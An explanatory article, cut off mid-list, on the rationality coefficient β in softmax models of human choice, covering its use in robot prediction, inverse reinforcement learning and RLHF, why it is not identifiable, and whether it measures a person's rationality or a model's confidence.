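# The rationality coefficient in models of human choice: a measure of rationality or of model confidence

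## The softmax model of human choice and its coefficient

The rationality coefficient, β (beta), is a number in the most common mathematical model of how people choose between options. It sets how much more often the modeled person chooses the better option. Roboticists and machine-learning researchers use the model to infer what people want from what they do.

Suppose a robot shares a room with a woman walking to a door. Its model treats the door as the only influence on her path, so it predicts a straight line. Halfway there, she curves away. She may have been distracted or careless, or she may have been avoiding spilled coffee that the model leaves out. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) recorded people walking around such a spill and replayed their paths to a simulated quadcopter whose model omitted it. Their paper, *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*,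 renamed β "model confidence".

### Options, rewards and the formula

An option is something the person could have done. A reward function gives each option a number, which is higher the more the person wants that option. Sometimes the options are explicit, as when a person watches two robot movements on a screen and picks one. In other cases the designer has to assume what the options were. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a person who switches a robot off as choosing between pressing the button and leaving it alone, and a person who demonstrates a movement as choosing among all the movements she could have made. They warn that a designer who assumes the wrong set of options may infer the wrong reward.

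Under the softmax choice model, which also goes by the names Boltzmann rationality and noisily rational choice, the probability of an option c is

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of c and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The exponential turns rewards of any sign into positive numbers, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If two routes differ in reward by 1, the model gives the better one a probability of 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. The odds between any two options are exp(β × the difference in reward), whatever other options are available, so the size of the difference matters too. At β = 1, a difference of 0.1 gives the better option a probability of 52.5%, while a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Mistakes that lose little reward are therefore common in the model, and those that lose a lot are rare. As β grows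 without limit, the probability of choosing anything but the best option falls to zero. As Jeon and colleagues point out, each choice then becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option's reward must be at least as high as that of every alternative.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes one process that yields the formula. The person perceives the worth of each option with a random error added, and picks the option that looks best at that moment. If the errors follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities match the formula exactly, with β multiplying the true worth. A large β makes the true differences large relative to the errors. The same process gives a different model if the errors follow another distribution.

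A walk is a series of choices, so the model scores each step by its value, Q, which is the step's reward plus the highest total reward that can follow it. Fisac and colleagues set the value of a walker's step to minus its length minus the straight-line distance left to the goal. If the goal is a door five metres away, a one-metre step straight ahead has a value of −5, and a one-metre step at 45 degrees to the line has a value of about −5.35. At β = 1, the straight step is only 1.4 times as likely as the diagonal one. At β = 10, it is about 33 times as likely, so the model assigns a low probability to a curved path.

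### Inferring what a person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas the softmax formula predicts behaviour from rewards. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) treats the task as Bayesian updating. The designer chooses a hypothesis space, the set of reward functions the system can consider, and gives each function a prior probability. After every observed action, the system multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the softmax model assigns to the action under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

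Inferring a reward function from behaviour gives a probability distribution over reward functions, because behaviour seldom singles out one. In an example from Ramachandran and Amir, an expert keeps returning to one state, from which he sometimes moves by chance to either of two others. A high reward at any of the three states would explain his behaviour.

β decides how fast the probabilities move. Suppose the hypothesis space holds two goals, the door on the left and a desk on the right, each with a prior of 50%, and suppose a step towards the true goal is worth 1 more than a step towards the other. The woman steps left. At β = 1 the probability of the door rises to 73%, and a second step left brings it to 88%. At β = 5 the first step alone brings it to 99.3%. At β = 0 it stays at 50% however long she walks, since the model then treats every step as random.

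The observation model is the assumed link between what a person wants and what she does. The data do not supply this model, and Van Roy (2025) writes in *Reward Learning* that anyone who wants to learn rewards from choices has to posit one. The softmax model is still the usual one in inverse reinforcement learning, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as the standard.

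Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that developers use to train language models on people's judgments, applies the same idea to pairs. A person reads two responses to a prompt and marks the better one. With only two options the softmax formula shrinks to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

Statisticians know this as the Bradley-Terry model. Developers fit a reward model, usually a neural network that scores each response, to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the technique, presents this way of fitting a reward model as the canonical one and the Bradley-Terry model as a useful approximation of human preferences. The model is often written without a coefficient, which, as Kaufmann and colleagues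 note, amounts to setting β to 1. They also describe a variant that allows for slips separately, by assuming that the labeller follows the formula 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise.

### Where the model can be wrong

A model family is misspecified when none of its members describes the process that produced the data. The error can be in the hypothesis space or in the observation model, and each requires a different fix.

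The hypothesis space is misspecified when it leaves out something the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot carrying a cup. Its owner pushes the arm down because she wants cups kept close to the table, but none of the objectives the robot can consider includes distance from the table. Ordinary Bayesian updating does not reveal the omission because, as Bobu and colleagues observe, it weighs which hypothesis is correct without considering whether any of them is. The rescaling step makes the probabilities of the hypotheses in the set add up to 1, even if all of them explain the person's behavior poorly. If the set held two equally likely objectives, and a push had a probability of 2% under the first and 1% under the second,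 the system would become two-thirds sure of the first.

The observation model can be wrong even when the right reward function is in the hypothesis space. The softmax model allows for noise, meaning unpatterned deviation from the best option, but not for systematic bias, meaning deviation in a predictable direction. Someone might take the slower of two routes to work every day out of habit, even though the faster one is worth 1 more to him. At β = 1, the model gives five slow mornings in a row a probability of about 1 in 700, and it still gives the faster route a probability of 73% on the sixth morning. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) describes Boltzmann rationality as the most common way of modelling people as reward-maximisers and criticises it for failing to capture systematically suboptimal behaviour.

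Bias of this sort also appears in the judgments that developers collect for RLHF. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. Collecting more answers would average out the noise but would not correct this error.

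People can also choose sensibly by a rule that the observation model leaves out. Van Roy gives an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where people compared short clips of play. Under the observation model, people judge a clip by the reward collected within it, but they also favour clips that bring the player closer to something valuable. The player must climb a ladder to reach a key, and the trained system stalled at the top of the ladder because the fitted reward function gave reward for the climb itself, which was only a means of reaching the key.

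The walker's curve could come from any of these sources. If she is avoiding a spill that the robot's model has no term for, the hypothesis space is too small. If she always drifts to one side when she looks at her phone, the observation model is wrong. A single random stumble is not a misspecification, because the softmax model already allows for it.

### Temperature, and other uses of the letter

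Some papers divide reward by a temperature, 1/β, instead of multiplying it by β. A high temperature therefore corresponds to a low β and near-random choice, and a low temperature to a high β and near-perfect choice. Ramachandran and Amir write their coefficient as α and give the temperature as 1/α.

It is better to check in the formula whether the parameter multiplies or divides the value of the action than to rely on its name, which is sometimes wrong. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) both call β a temperature parameter, although it multiplies the value. Ho, Littman and colleagues make the opposite mistake in *Showing versus Doing*. They divide by a parameter λ and call it an inverse temperature, though the expert in their model chooses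 perfectly as λ approaches 0.

Work on RLHF can also use the symbol β for a different quantity. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), β is the weight on a penalty that keeps the trained language model close to a reference model, and a higher β keeps it closer. People's preferences in the same paper follow a Bradley-Terry formula with no coefficient, so β does not measure anything about the people who gave them.

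### Two readings of the coefficient

On the rationality reading, β describes how reliably a person acts on her preferences. A low value means she often fails to choose what she wants.

On the model-confidence reading, β describes how well the system's model explains her behaviour. A low value means the model is missing something, and she may be choosing well.

The algebra is the same whether β represents a person's rationality or confidence in the model, and some authors use both readings. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) call β a pedestrian's rationality coefficient and, a few lines later, say it can also be interpreted as confidence in the behavioural model. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) traces the parameter to cognitive science,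 where it represents a person's rationality, and then uses it to represent confidence in a robot's predictions. Jeon and colleagues use only the rationality reading, as do Horter and colleagues.

The difference matters in practice when a system has to act on a low value. When the walker leaves the straight line, the robot can carry on with its plan, ask her where she is going (or keep its distance until her path is clearer, if it can't ask), or use the curve to revise its model of the room. The old plan will probably work if she merely walked badly, because the door is still her goal, but if she is avoiding something, the plan relies on a wrong prediction of where she will be in two seconds.

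Developers who train language models face the same decision about a labeller's odd answers. Horter and colleagues use a language model to estimate how likely each answer is to reflect a cognitive bias, and they lower β for answers that are more likely to be biased so that those answers count for less. But a labeller who cares about a quality that the reward model cannot represent would also give answers that fit it badly, and a developer who discounted those answers would lose evidence of what the reward model lacks.

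## What a fitted coefficient measures

A robot or developer that reacts to a low β needs a standard for what counts as low. The softmax formula does not provide one, because β appears only as a multiplier on reward. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability the same.

### The unit of reward

With distances in metres, the walker's straight step was worth −5 and her diagonal step −5.35, which made the straight one 1.4 times as likely at β = 1. In centimetres the steps are worth −500 and −535, so β has to be 0.01 to give the same odds, though she walks no differently. The unit of β is therefore one over the unit of reward, and a β of 1 can't be interpreted without knowing what a reward of 1 represents. Adding 10 to the reward of every option doesn't change the odds, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same number.

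Observing more choices does not help separate β from the differences in reward, because choices determine only their product. β is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not fix it uniquely. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides, *Multinomial logit*, set the scale parameter to 1 for this reason and note that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing". A person may really be erratic or really care little about the outcome, but we cannot tell which from her choices.

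The usual remedy is a normalisation, a convention that fixes the size of either β or the rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets the temperature to 1 and expresses all rewards in the resulting units, a choice it describes as standard. Developers who leave β out of a reward model for a language model do the same. The fitted rewards then reflect the labellers' consistency as well as the strength of their preferences. If the reward model scores one response 2 points above another, the labellers may have a mild preference that they express consistently or a strong one that they express erratically.

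A model can fix the size of the rewards and leave β free, but the value of β then depends on the convention used to fix the size. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers how much weight a user gives to each of several qualities from her choices between pairs of outputs, and makes the weights add up to 1. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) makes the squares of the weights add up to 1, as does some work in robot learning. Suppose the choices show that β times the weight is 3 for one quality and 4 for another. Under the first convention, the weights are 3/7 and 4/7, and β is 7. Under the second, the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 5.

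Setting β = 1 can be a strong assumption, even though it looks like a neutral default. Shen and colleagues rescale each comparison so that the weighted difference in reward never exceeds 1. At β = 1, their model could therefore never give the preferred output a probability above 73%. They estimate the temperature instead of fixing it, so that the model can also describe a decisive user.

### Blind inverse game theory

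Virk and colleagues study the ambiguity in two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player follows the softmax formula, where the reward of an action is its average payoff against the opponent's mix of actions. When both players respond to each other this way, the game is in a quantal response equilibrium. A researcher wants to recover the payoffs from the play she observes, but earlier methods based on this equilibrium required her to know the players' temperature in advance. Virk and colleagues point out that without the temperature, she cannot tell a careful player in a low-stakes game from an erratic player in a high-stakes one.

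Their method assumes that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the two actions. It has two steps:

1. The researcher counts how often each player uses each action and takes the logarithms of the ratios between these frequencies. In equilibrium the logarithms are linear in the weights divided by the temperature, so least squares recovers that quotient.
2. She assumes a length for the vector of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), usually 1. The temperature is the assumed length divided by the length of the fitted vector.

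Virk and colleagues prove that the equilibrium determines both the weights and the temperature if the correct length of the weight vector is given and two conditions hold. The play must yield enough independent equations to determine every weight, and it must not be uniformly random.

They tested the method on simulated games with 10 actions per player, five features and a true temperature of 2. It recovered the weights from 10,000 observed plays with an average error of 0.12. An earlier method had an error of 0.14 when its temperature was set correctly, 0.50 when it was set to 1, and 1.04 when it was set to 4. The two large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. The true weight vector has length 1, so an estimate half as long is off by 0.5 and one twice as long is off by 1, even if the relative weights are right.

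The new method did well because Virk and colleagues gave it the true length, which cannot be inferred from the choices. When they gave it a wrong length, the relative weights stayed accurate, but the estimated temperature was off by the same factor as the length. For example, a length ten times too large turns a temperature of 2 into 20. The method therefore replaces an assumption about how rational the players are with one about how much they care, and its estimate of their rationality is only as accurate as that assumption.

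In another test they withheld one of the five features from the estimator. The estimates of the relative weights and the predicted play still improved with more data, and they concluded that the method remains useful under mild misspecification. They did not measure the error in the temperature, but the formula suggests that the estimated temperature would rise. If the five features are unrelated and matter equally, the four remaining weights have a combined length of about 0.89. A researcher who assumes a length of 1 would then estimate a temperature of about 2.24 instead of 2, and the players would look less rational because she had left out a feature.

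### Comparing people

An outside measure of reward removes the ambiguity. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, whose values the researcher knows independently of the choices.

*How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* describes an experiment that had such a measure. One subject looked at two boxes of colour on a screen and clicked the redder one. The red level of each box, on a scale from 0 to 255, took the place of reward. In 6,100 trials the subject made mistakes 9% of the time, mostly when the colours were close. Here, a coefficient per unit of red measures how well the subject tells reds apart. In a second experiment, the subject favoured one of the two boxes by about 60 to 40, although each held the redder colour equally often. The paper suggests eye dominance or an easier mouse movement as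 the cause. A model with no term for the position of the box would treat this bias as noise, which would lower the fitted coefficient.

Preferences rarely have a scale like this. The same paper warns that marketing researchers who compare fitted weights between groups of customers may mistake a difference in consistency for a difference in taste. In 1993, Swait and Louviere had already raised the problem of comparing such models.

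The same problem affects comparisons of β between groups. Suppose two groups of passengers choose between buses by journey time and fare. In the first group, β times the weight on a minute is −0.2, and β times the weight on a pound is −1. In the second group, both figures are half as large. If the groups have the same tastes, the second group's β is half the first's. Now suppose the second group's figures are −0.2 and −0.5. The second group could have the same β as the first and care half as much about money, or it could have half the β and care twice as much about time. Both explanations fit the choices equally well, so the ratio between two groups' coefficients is meaningful only if the groups share a reward function.

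*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* addresses a related dispute about individual consumers. Some researchers argue that much of the apparent variation in taste is variation in scale, with all of a consumer's weights rising or falling together, and conclude that some consumers choose more randomly than others. The paper fits a model that allows for both kinds of variation to 10 data sets. Such evidence can show that the weights move together but not that randomness is the reason, because a consumer has the same choice probabilities as one who cares twice as much about every feature of a product but is half as consistent.

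Horter and colleagues lower β for answers that are likely to reflect a bias, and their method mostly avoids this difficulty because all the answers feed one reward model. Doubling every β and halving the rewards would leave the predicted answers unchanged, so only the ratio between the β of a suspect answer and the β of a trusted one matters. That ratio still depends on the assumption that the same reward function underlies both answers.

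### The condition for β̂

Once the designer has fixed the options, the reward function and its scale, the data do pick out a value. The fitted coefficient, β̂, is the β that makes the observed choices most probable. If a person makes n choices from the same set of options and their average modelled reward is r̄, the logarithm of their probability is

log L(β) = n × (β × r̄ − log Z(β))

where Z(β) = Σ exp(β × r(c)) is the sum at the bottom of the softmax formula. The slope of log Z(β) is the reward that the model expects, Σ P(c) × r(c), because differentiating each exponential brings down a factor of r(c). At the peak the slope of log L(β) is zero, which gives the condition

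Σ P(c) × r(c) = r̄

At the fitted value β̂, the model's expected reward equals the average reward it assigns to the observed choices. Expected reward rises with β whenever the options differ in reward, so at most one value of β can make the two equal. If the options change from one occasion to the next, both quantities are averages over the occasions.

The person's choices enter this condition only through their average reward. Take three routes, A, B and C, with modelled rewards of 1, 0 and −1:

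| Average modelled reward | Shortfall from the best route | β̂ | Predicted shares of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 2 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |
| 0.58 | 0.42 | 1 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 49.5%, 31.0%, 19.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 33.3% each |
| −0.30 | 1.30 | −0.47 | 19.5%, 31.0%, 49.5% |
| −1 | 2 | minus infinity | 0%, 0%, 100% |

Small samples easily produce the extremes. Someone who has walked five times and taken A each time has no finite β̂.

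### The satisficing theorem

Jeon and colleagues derive the same equation from a theory of behaviour, Herbert Simon's proposal that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. They model a satisficer as someone whose expected reward falls short of the best available by a fixed amount, ε. Many patterns of choice have the same shortfall. Jeon and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, because any other would build in further assumptions about the person.

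The result is the softmax model, and their theorem links each ε between zero and the gap from the best option to the worst to exactly one β. As ε grows, β falls, reaching 0 when the person does no better than choosing at random. Beyond that point β is negative, so worse options become more likely than better ones, and in the limit the person always picks the worst. Jeon and colleagues call this case anti-rational. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) gives a similar derivation for whole trajectories and uses β to allow for different distances from optimal behaviour.

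The condition that determines β̂ is the theorem's constraint on expected reward, with the observed shortfall in place of ε. β̂ is therefore the average shortfall in modelled reward, expressed on another scale. The theorem identifies the distribution to assume when only the shortfall is known, but people may not choose that way. For example, a satisficer who accepts any route worth at least 0, and takes A on 30% of days and B on 70%, has an average shortfall of 0.7. A softmax walker at β = 0.47 has the same shortfall but takes C about one day in five, a route the satisficer never takes.

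The formula's derivation from Gumbel-distributed errors also works when people choose flawlessly. In the economists' version, which van der Laan and colleagues describe, each random term is a part of the option's value that the person can see and the researcher cannot, and the person always chooses the option with the highest total value. A low β then means that the hidden parts are large compared with the modelled rewards, not that the person makes mistakes.

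### The closest member of a wrong family

The fitting procedure returns a β̂ even if the softmax model does not describe how the person chooses. White (1982) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* that, under general conditions, as the data grow, such an estimate converges to the value that brings the model closest to the true process.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to the model's probability, averaged using the true probabilities. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. In a review of White's later monograph, Shalizi describes the estimate as converging to the best approximation to the truth rather than to the truth itself.

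White cautions that the value the estimate converges to, although it gives the best approximation, might not equal the quantity the researcher wants to measure, and that the standard significance tests are invalid when the model is misspecified.

Bayesian updating behaves the same way. Shen and colleagues prove, for their model of pairwise choices, that the probabilities concentrate on the weights and temperature with the lowest average log-loss. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the user's choice. The proof assumes that the comparisons are varied enough and that a lowest value exists, but not that the model is correct. A system can therefore become almost certain of a low β simply because it has seen many choices.

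*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a softmax model with a learned β can approximate many known systematic biases and so improve the inferred rewards. The learned β then reflects bias as well as noise.

### Two walkers with the same coefficient

Two people walk to work by the three routes in the table. The first wants what the model assumes he wants but chooses carelessly, taking routes A, B and C on 50%, 30% and 20% of days.

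The second never makes a mistake. She takes A when it is dry, which is 65% of days, and C when A is wet. B is wet on the same days as A, so she never uses it. The model has no term for wet ground.

His average modelled reward is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and hers is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. Both therefore get a β̂ of about 0.47, and the model makes the same predictions for both:

| Route | Careless walker | Flawless walker | Model at β̂ = 0.47 |
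|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 65% | 49.5% |
| B | 30% | 0% | 31% |
| C | 20% | 35% | 19.5% |

The model fits him almost perfectly, with a divergence of 0.0003. For her, the lowest divergence any β gives is 0.38.

The overall likelihood does not distinguish the two walkers either, because it too depends on the choices only through their average reward. The average log-probability per walk is −1.03 for both, compared with −1.10 for a model that picks routes at random. A developer who checked only whether the fitted model beat chance would see the same slight improvement for both. To tell the walkers apart, she would have to compare the predicted share of walks on each route with the observed share, as tests based on the pattern of misfit do. Over 100 walks, the model predicts 31 on route B, while the careless walker takes it about 30 times and the flawless walker never does.

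The usual standard error does not distinguish the two walkers either. After 100 walks, the standard formula gives β̂ a standard error of 0.13 for both. That is about right for him. Her rewards are always 1 or −1, never 0, so they vary more than the model predicts. If the weather is independent from day to day, the standard error of her β̂ is about 0.16.

Her coefficient also changes with the weather. In a dry season, when A is wet on only 10% of days, her β̂ rises to about 1.7, although the reward function still lacks a term for wet ground. The model then predicts that she will take B on about 15% of days. In a season when A is wet on 65% of days, her average modelled reward is −0.3 and her β̂ is −0.47, which is anti-rational in Jeon and colleagues' terms.

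If the designer adds wet ground to the reward function, so that C has the highest reward on wet days, the person choosing the route takes the best one every time and her β̂ has no finite value, although she has followed the same rule throughout. β̂ measures how well her choices agree with the reward function in the model, so a low value could mean either that she chose badly or that the designer left something out. A high value does not show that the model is right, since β̂ was high in the dry season even though the model was missing the same term.

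## The coefficient as a property of the person

The careless walker knew which route he wanted and often failed to take it. On the rationality reading, most people are somewhat like him, and β̂ estimates how prone they are to this kind of mistake.

People make mistakes by their own standards. The subject who had to click the redder of two boxes got 9% of trials wrong, and a preference for duller reds is not a plausible explanation. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, draws on the philosopher Isaac Levi, who separated a person's commitment to a standard from her performance under it. Someone who gets a sum wrong, for example, is usually still committed to the laws of arithmetic. Someone can likewise be committed to maximising expected utility (the total value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is) and sometimes fall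 short. Helzner treats the coefficient as her tendency to live up to that commitment, separate from what she believes and what she wants. This separation is useful for inferring goals from behaviour, because a system can work out what a person wants without assuming that she always gets it.

A mathematical result also supports calling β a measure of rationality. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) shows that when an agent follows the softmax formula through a series of discounted decisions, its expected total reward never falls as β rises. So if two softmax choosers have the same rewards and options, the one with the higher β can expect to do at least as well by its own standards. The result doesn't extend to people whose choices the formula describes badly.

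### Luce's axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the rule behind the formula in 1959. Suppose a commuter takes route A twice as often as route B when only those two are open. Luce's axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that she still take A twice as often as B after route C opens. The axiom implies that each option has a positive weight and that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its weight. It does not explain why her choices vary.

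Getting from weights to the softmax formula takes a further assumption about how weight depends on reward. Pitis assumes that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their rewards. Write those odds as ψ(d) for a difference of d. If A is better than B by d₁, and B is better than C by d₂, then the odds of A against C are ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂). But A is better than C by d₁ + d₂, so

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

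If better options are also more likely to be chosen, the only functions that satisfy this equation are the exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(β × d) with β above zero. The coefficient is the constant β. The argument does not fix its value, and Pitis writes that "No axiomatization determines β."

Luce modelled people, whereas Pitis uses the axioms to say how a designer should build an artificial agent. Two more axioms, about the value of a set of options, imply that the set is worth the expected reward plus a premium of 1/β times the entropy of the choice. Pitis interprets the premium as the value of being able to choose instead of having an outcome imposed. On this interpretation, a low β goes with a large premium on keeping options open and is not a defect.

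People who choose sensibly can violate the axiom. Pitis gives the example of a language model with 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91% and the distinct response about 9%. A person who first decided between the two ideas and then picked a wording might choose the distinct response half the time. No value of β would fit her choices, because β multiplies differences in reward, and here the rewards are all equal. With only two options, any rule that favours the better option satisfies the axiom, so the axiom can't justify the softmax formula for the pairwise comparisons that developers collect from labellers.

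### Random utility and Harold Zurcher's buses

John Yellott showed in 1977 that if the errors in the options' values are independent, follow a common distribution and apply to three or more options, Luce's axiom holds only when that distribution is Gumbel. Gumbel errors have a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so at β = 1 they typically shift each option's value up or down by about 1.28 units of reward.

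A psychologist can interpret the random term as misperception. For Daniel McFadden, the economist who made the formula a standard tool for studying choices such as how people travel, it could also represent individual tastes and features of the options that the economist had not measured, such as constant crowding on a bus. In this economists' version of the derivation, even someone who chooses flawlessly can have a low β.

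John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines extends this idea to a series of decisions. Harold Zurcher managed maintenance for the buses in Madison, Wisconsin, and had to decide each month whether to replace an engine. Rust modelled Zurcher as replacing engines optimally, given each bus's mileage and other facts about it that only Zurcher could see. Rust represented those unseen facts with Gumbel terms, which gives the model the same form as the step-by-step softmax that roboticists fit to walkers. Pitis notes that economists had this form decades before reinforcement learning researchers did. Rust assumed that Zurcher was fully competent and that the modeller lacked information. Economists were thus working with the essentials of the model-confidence reading about thirty years before Fisac and colleagues called β "model confidence".

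### Errors that other people expect

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought the formula into game theory in 1995 with quantal response equilibrium, in which each player allows for the randomness in the other's play. The usual account is that players make errors and know that their opponents do too. The equations also fit players who never err but whose payoffs have a private component. The opponent then, like McFadden's economist, treats as random something the player herself knows.

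Roboticists took the formula partly from cognitive science, where Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used it to explain how people read each other's intentions. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), people watched a figure move across a simple map and judged which of several goals it was heading for. The model of the observer is essentially the Bayesian updating described earlier, with a softmax planner inside it. β sets how far the observer expects others to stray from the best path. Researchers who fit β to these judgments learn about the observers, since the figure on the screen has no rationality to measure. Likewise, the β that a robot assumes for a pedestrian is the robot's expectation about the pedestrian.

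### β as the price of thinking

A further group of theories starts from the cost of deciding well. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2013) describe a person who starts from a default set of choice probabilities, p₀, and pays for every departure from it. The payment is 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between her actual probabilities and the default. The choice probabilities that maximise expected reward after this payment are proportional to

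p₀(c) × exp(β × r(c))

When the default is an even split, this is the softmax formula. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay reached a similar result in 2015 from rational inattention, the theory that people decide how much to find out before they choose. In their model, the default is how often the person picks each option overall.

Suppose two routes have rewards of 1 and 0, and the walker tosses a coin by default. At β = 1, each nat of thinking (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit) subtracts 1 unit of reward. Thinking until she has a 73% chance of taking the better route raises her expected reward by 0.23 and subtracts 0.11. Thinking until she has a 99.3% chance would raise it by 0.49 but subtract 0.65, so she would do better to toss the coin. At β = 5, each nat subtracts only 0.2, so reaching 99.3% subtracts 0.13 and leaves her better off than tossing the coin.

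She takes the worse route on 27% of days at β = 1, but it would be odd to call her irrational, because she could not improve on her policy given the effort that thinking takes. Her β reflects how much effort thinking takes her in that setting, so it could fall because she is tired or because the timetable is hard to read.

All of these accounts can produce the same choice probabilities from the same rewards. A researcher who has only the fitted formula cannot tell whether the commuter misjudges routes, knows something the researcher doesn't, or is saving his attention for more important things.

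### What a trait would have to do

If β describes the person, changing the person should change it while the model stays fixed. In particular:

- People who choose more consistently than others in one task should do so in other tasks.
- β should rise with practice and fall when people have to hurry.
- β should rise when more is at stake, because people take more care.

McFadden's interpretation gives no obvious reason to expect the coefficient to drop under time pressure, since hurrying a commuter doesn't change which features the economist recorded. The account based on the effort of thinking does predict a drop, because thinking is harder when time is short.

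It is harder to test whether higher stakes raise β, because the formula already makes choices more consistent when the options differ by more, even if β stays the same. At β = 1 per pound, a person picks the better of two options 95% of the time when they differ by £3. To show that β had risen, an experimenter would have to find her choosing the better option more than 95% of the time at £3. Ortega and Braun's theory predicts that β will not rise with the stakes if the price of thinking stays fixed.

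β would not have to be constant to count as a trait. Running speed depends on the ground and the distance, and coaches still find it useful to say that one athlete is faster than another. But anyone who uses a runner's time on a track to predict her time on sand needs to know how far the ranking carries over, and how much everyone slows down.

### Turning up the randomness in a language model

An experimenter can add randomness directly to a language model's choices by raising its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model outputs something other than its most probable next word. Helzner varied the temperature of two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test whether a fitted coefficient responds.

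Each model did two tasks. In one, it chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, it chose between gambles on urns that paid from $0 to $3, some with unclear odds. Every problem had two to four options, and Helzner collected about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. Before choosing, the model wrote an assessment of each option. An embedding model turned the assessments into vectors, and the statistical model inferred beliefs and utilities from the vectors and choices. Helzner set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, which gives the coefficient a definite unit.

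On the urns, GPT-4o's estimated coefficient fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 84 at temperature 1 and 52 at temperature 1.5. If one gamble's expected utility is 0.02 higher than another's, its chance of being chosen is 90% with a coefficient of 110 and 74% with a coefficient of 52. The posterior probability that the coefficient declines with temperature was 0.98 for the urns and 0.99 for the claims.

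Claude's estimates moved up and down without a clear trend. The probability of a decline was 0.77 for the urns and 0.56 for the claims. These results do not rule out an effect of temperature on Claude, because Helzner calculated that the claims experiment could reliably detect only a fall of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, and GPT-4o's fall on the same task was about 25.

The GPT-4o result supports the rationality reading, because Helzner made the chooser more random and the coefficient dropped. The values at temperature 0 are harder to interpret. Sampling adds almost no randomness there, yet the coefficient was only 110 for GPT-4o on the urns and 85 for Claude. The prior, which keeps the estimate finite, may partly explain this, but the rest is presumably due to choices that the fitted expected utilities don't account for. Helzner warns that a low coefficient could equally come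 from an agent that maximises something else, or whose preferences shift during the session.

It is also unclear whether the coefficient is a property of the language model. Temperature affected both the written assessments and the choices, so the estimate describes the whole procedure. An OpenAI embedding model processed the assessments from both language models, and Helzner points out that it may lose distinctions that affected Claude's choices. Claude could then appear less sensitive to expected utility even if its choices were no worse. Helzner therefore compares coefficients only within one design and declines to rank the two models by rationality.

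### The same people in three tasks

Psychologists routinely fit β to people who learn by trial and error and often treat it as a characteristic of the individual, but they don't agree on which one. *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal*, a study of gambling and cocaine use disorders, calls β "reinforcement sensitivity" and gives inverse temperature and the balance between exploration and exploitation as other names for it. Its best-fitting model has separate parameters for people's tendency to choose the same side or the same picture again regardless of the last outcome. Without those parameters, some of that tendency could have been mistaken for a low β.

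Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, checked whether such numbers carry over between tasks. They gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning games in one session:

- In the butterfly game, players learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. A correct choice paid off 70% of the time and a wrong one 30%.
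- In the box game, one of two boxes held a gold coin 75% of the time and the other was always empty. The boxes swapped roles without warning.
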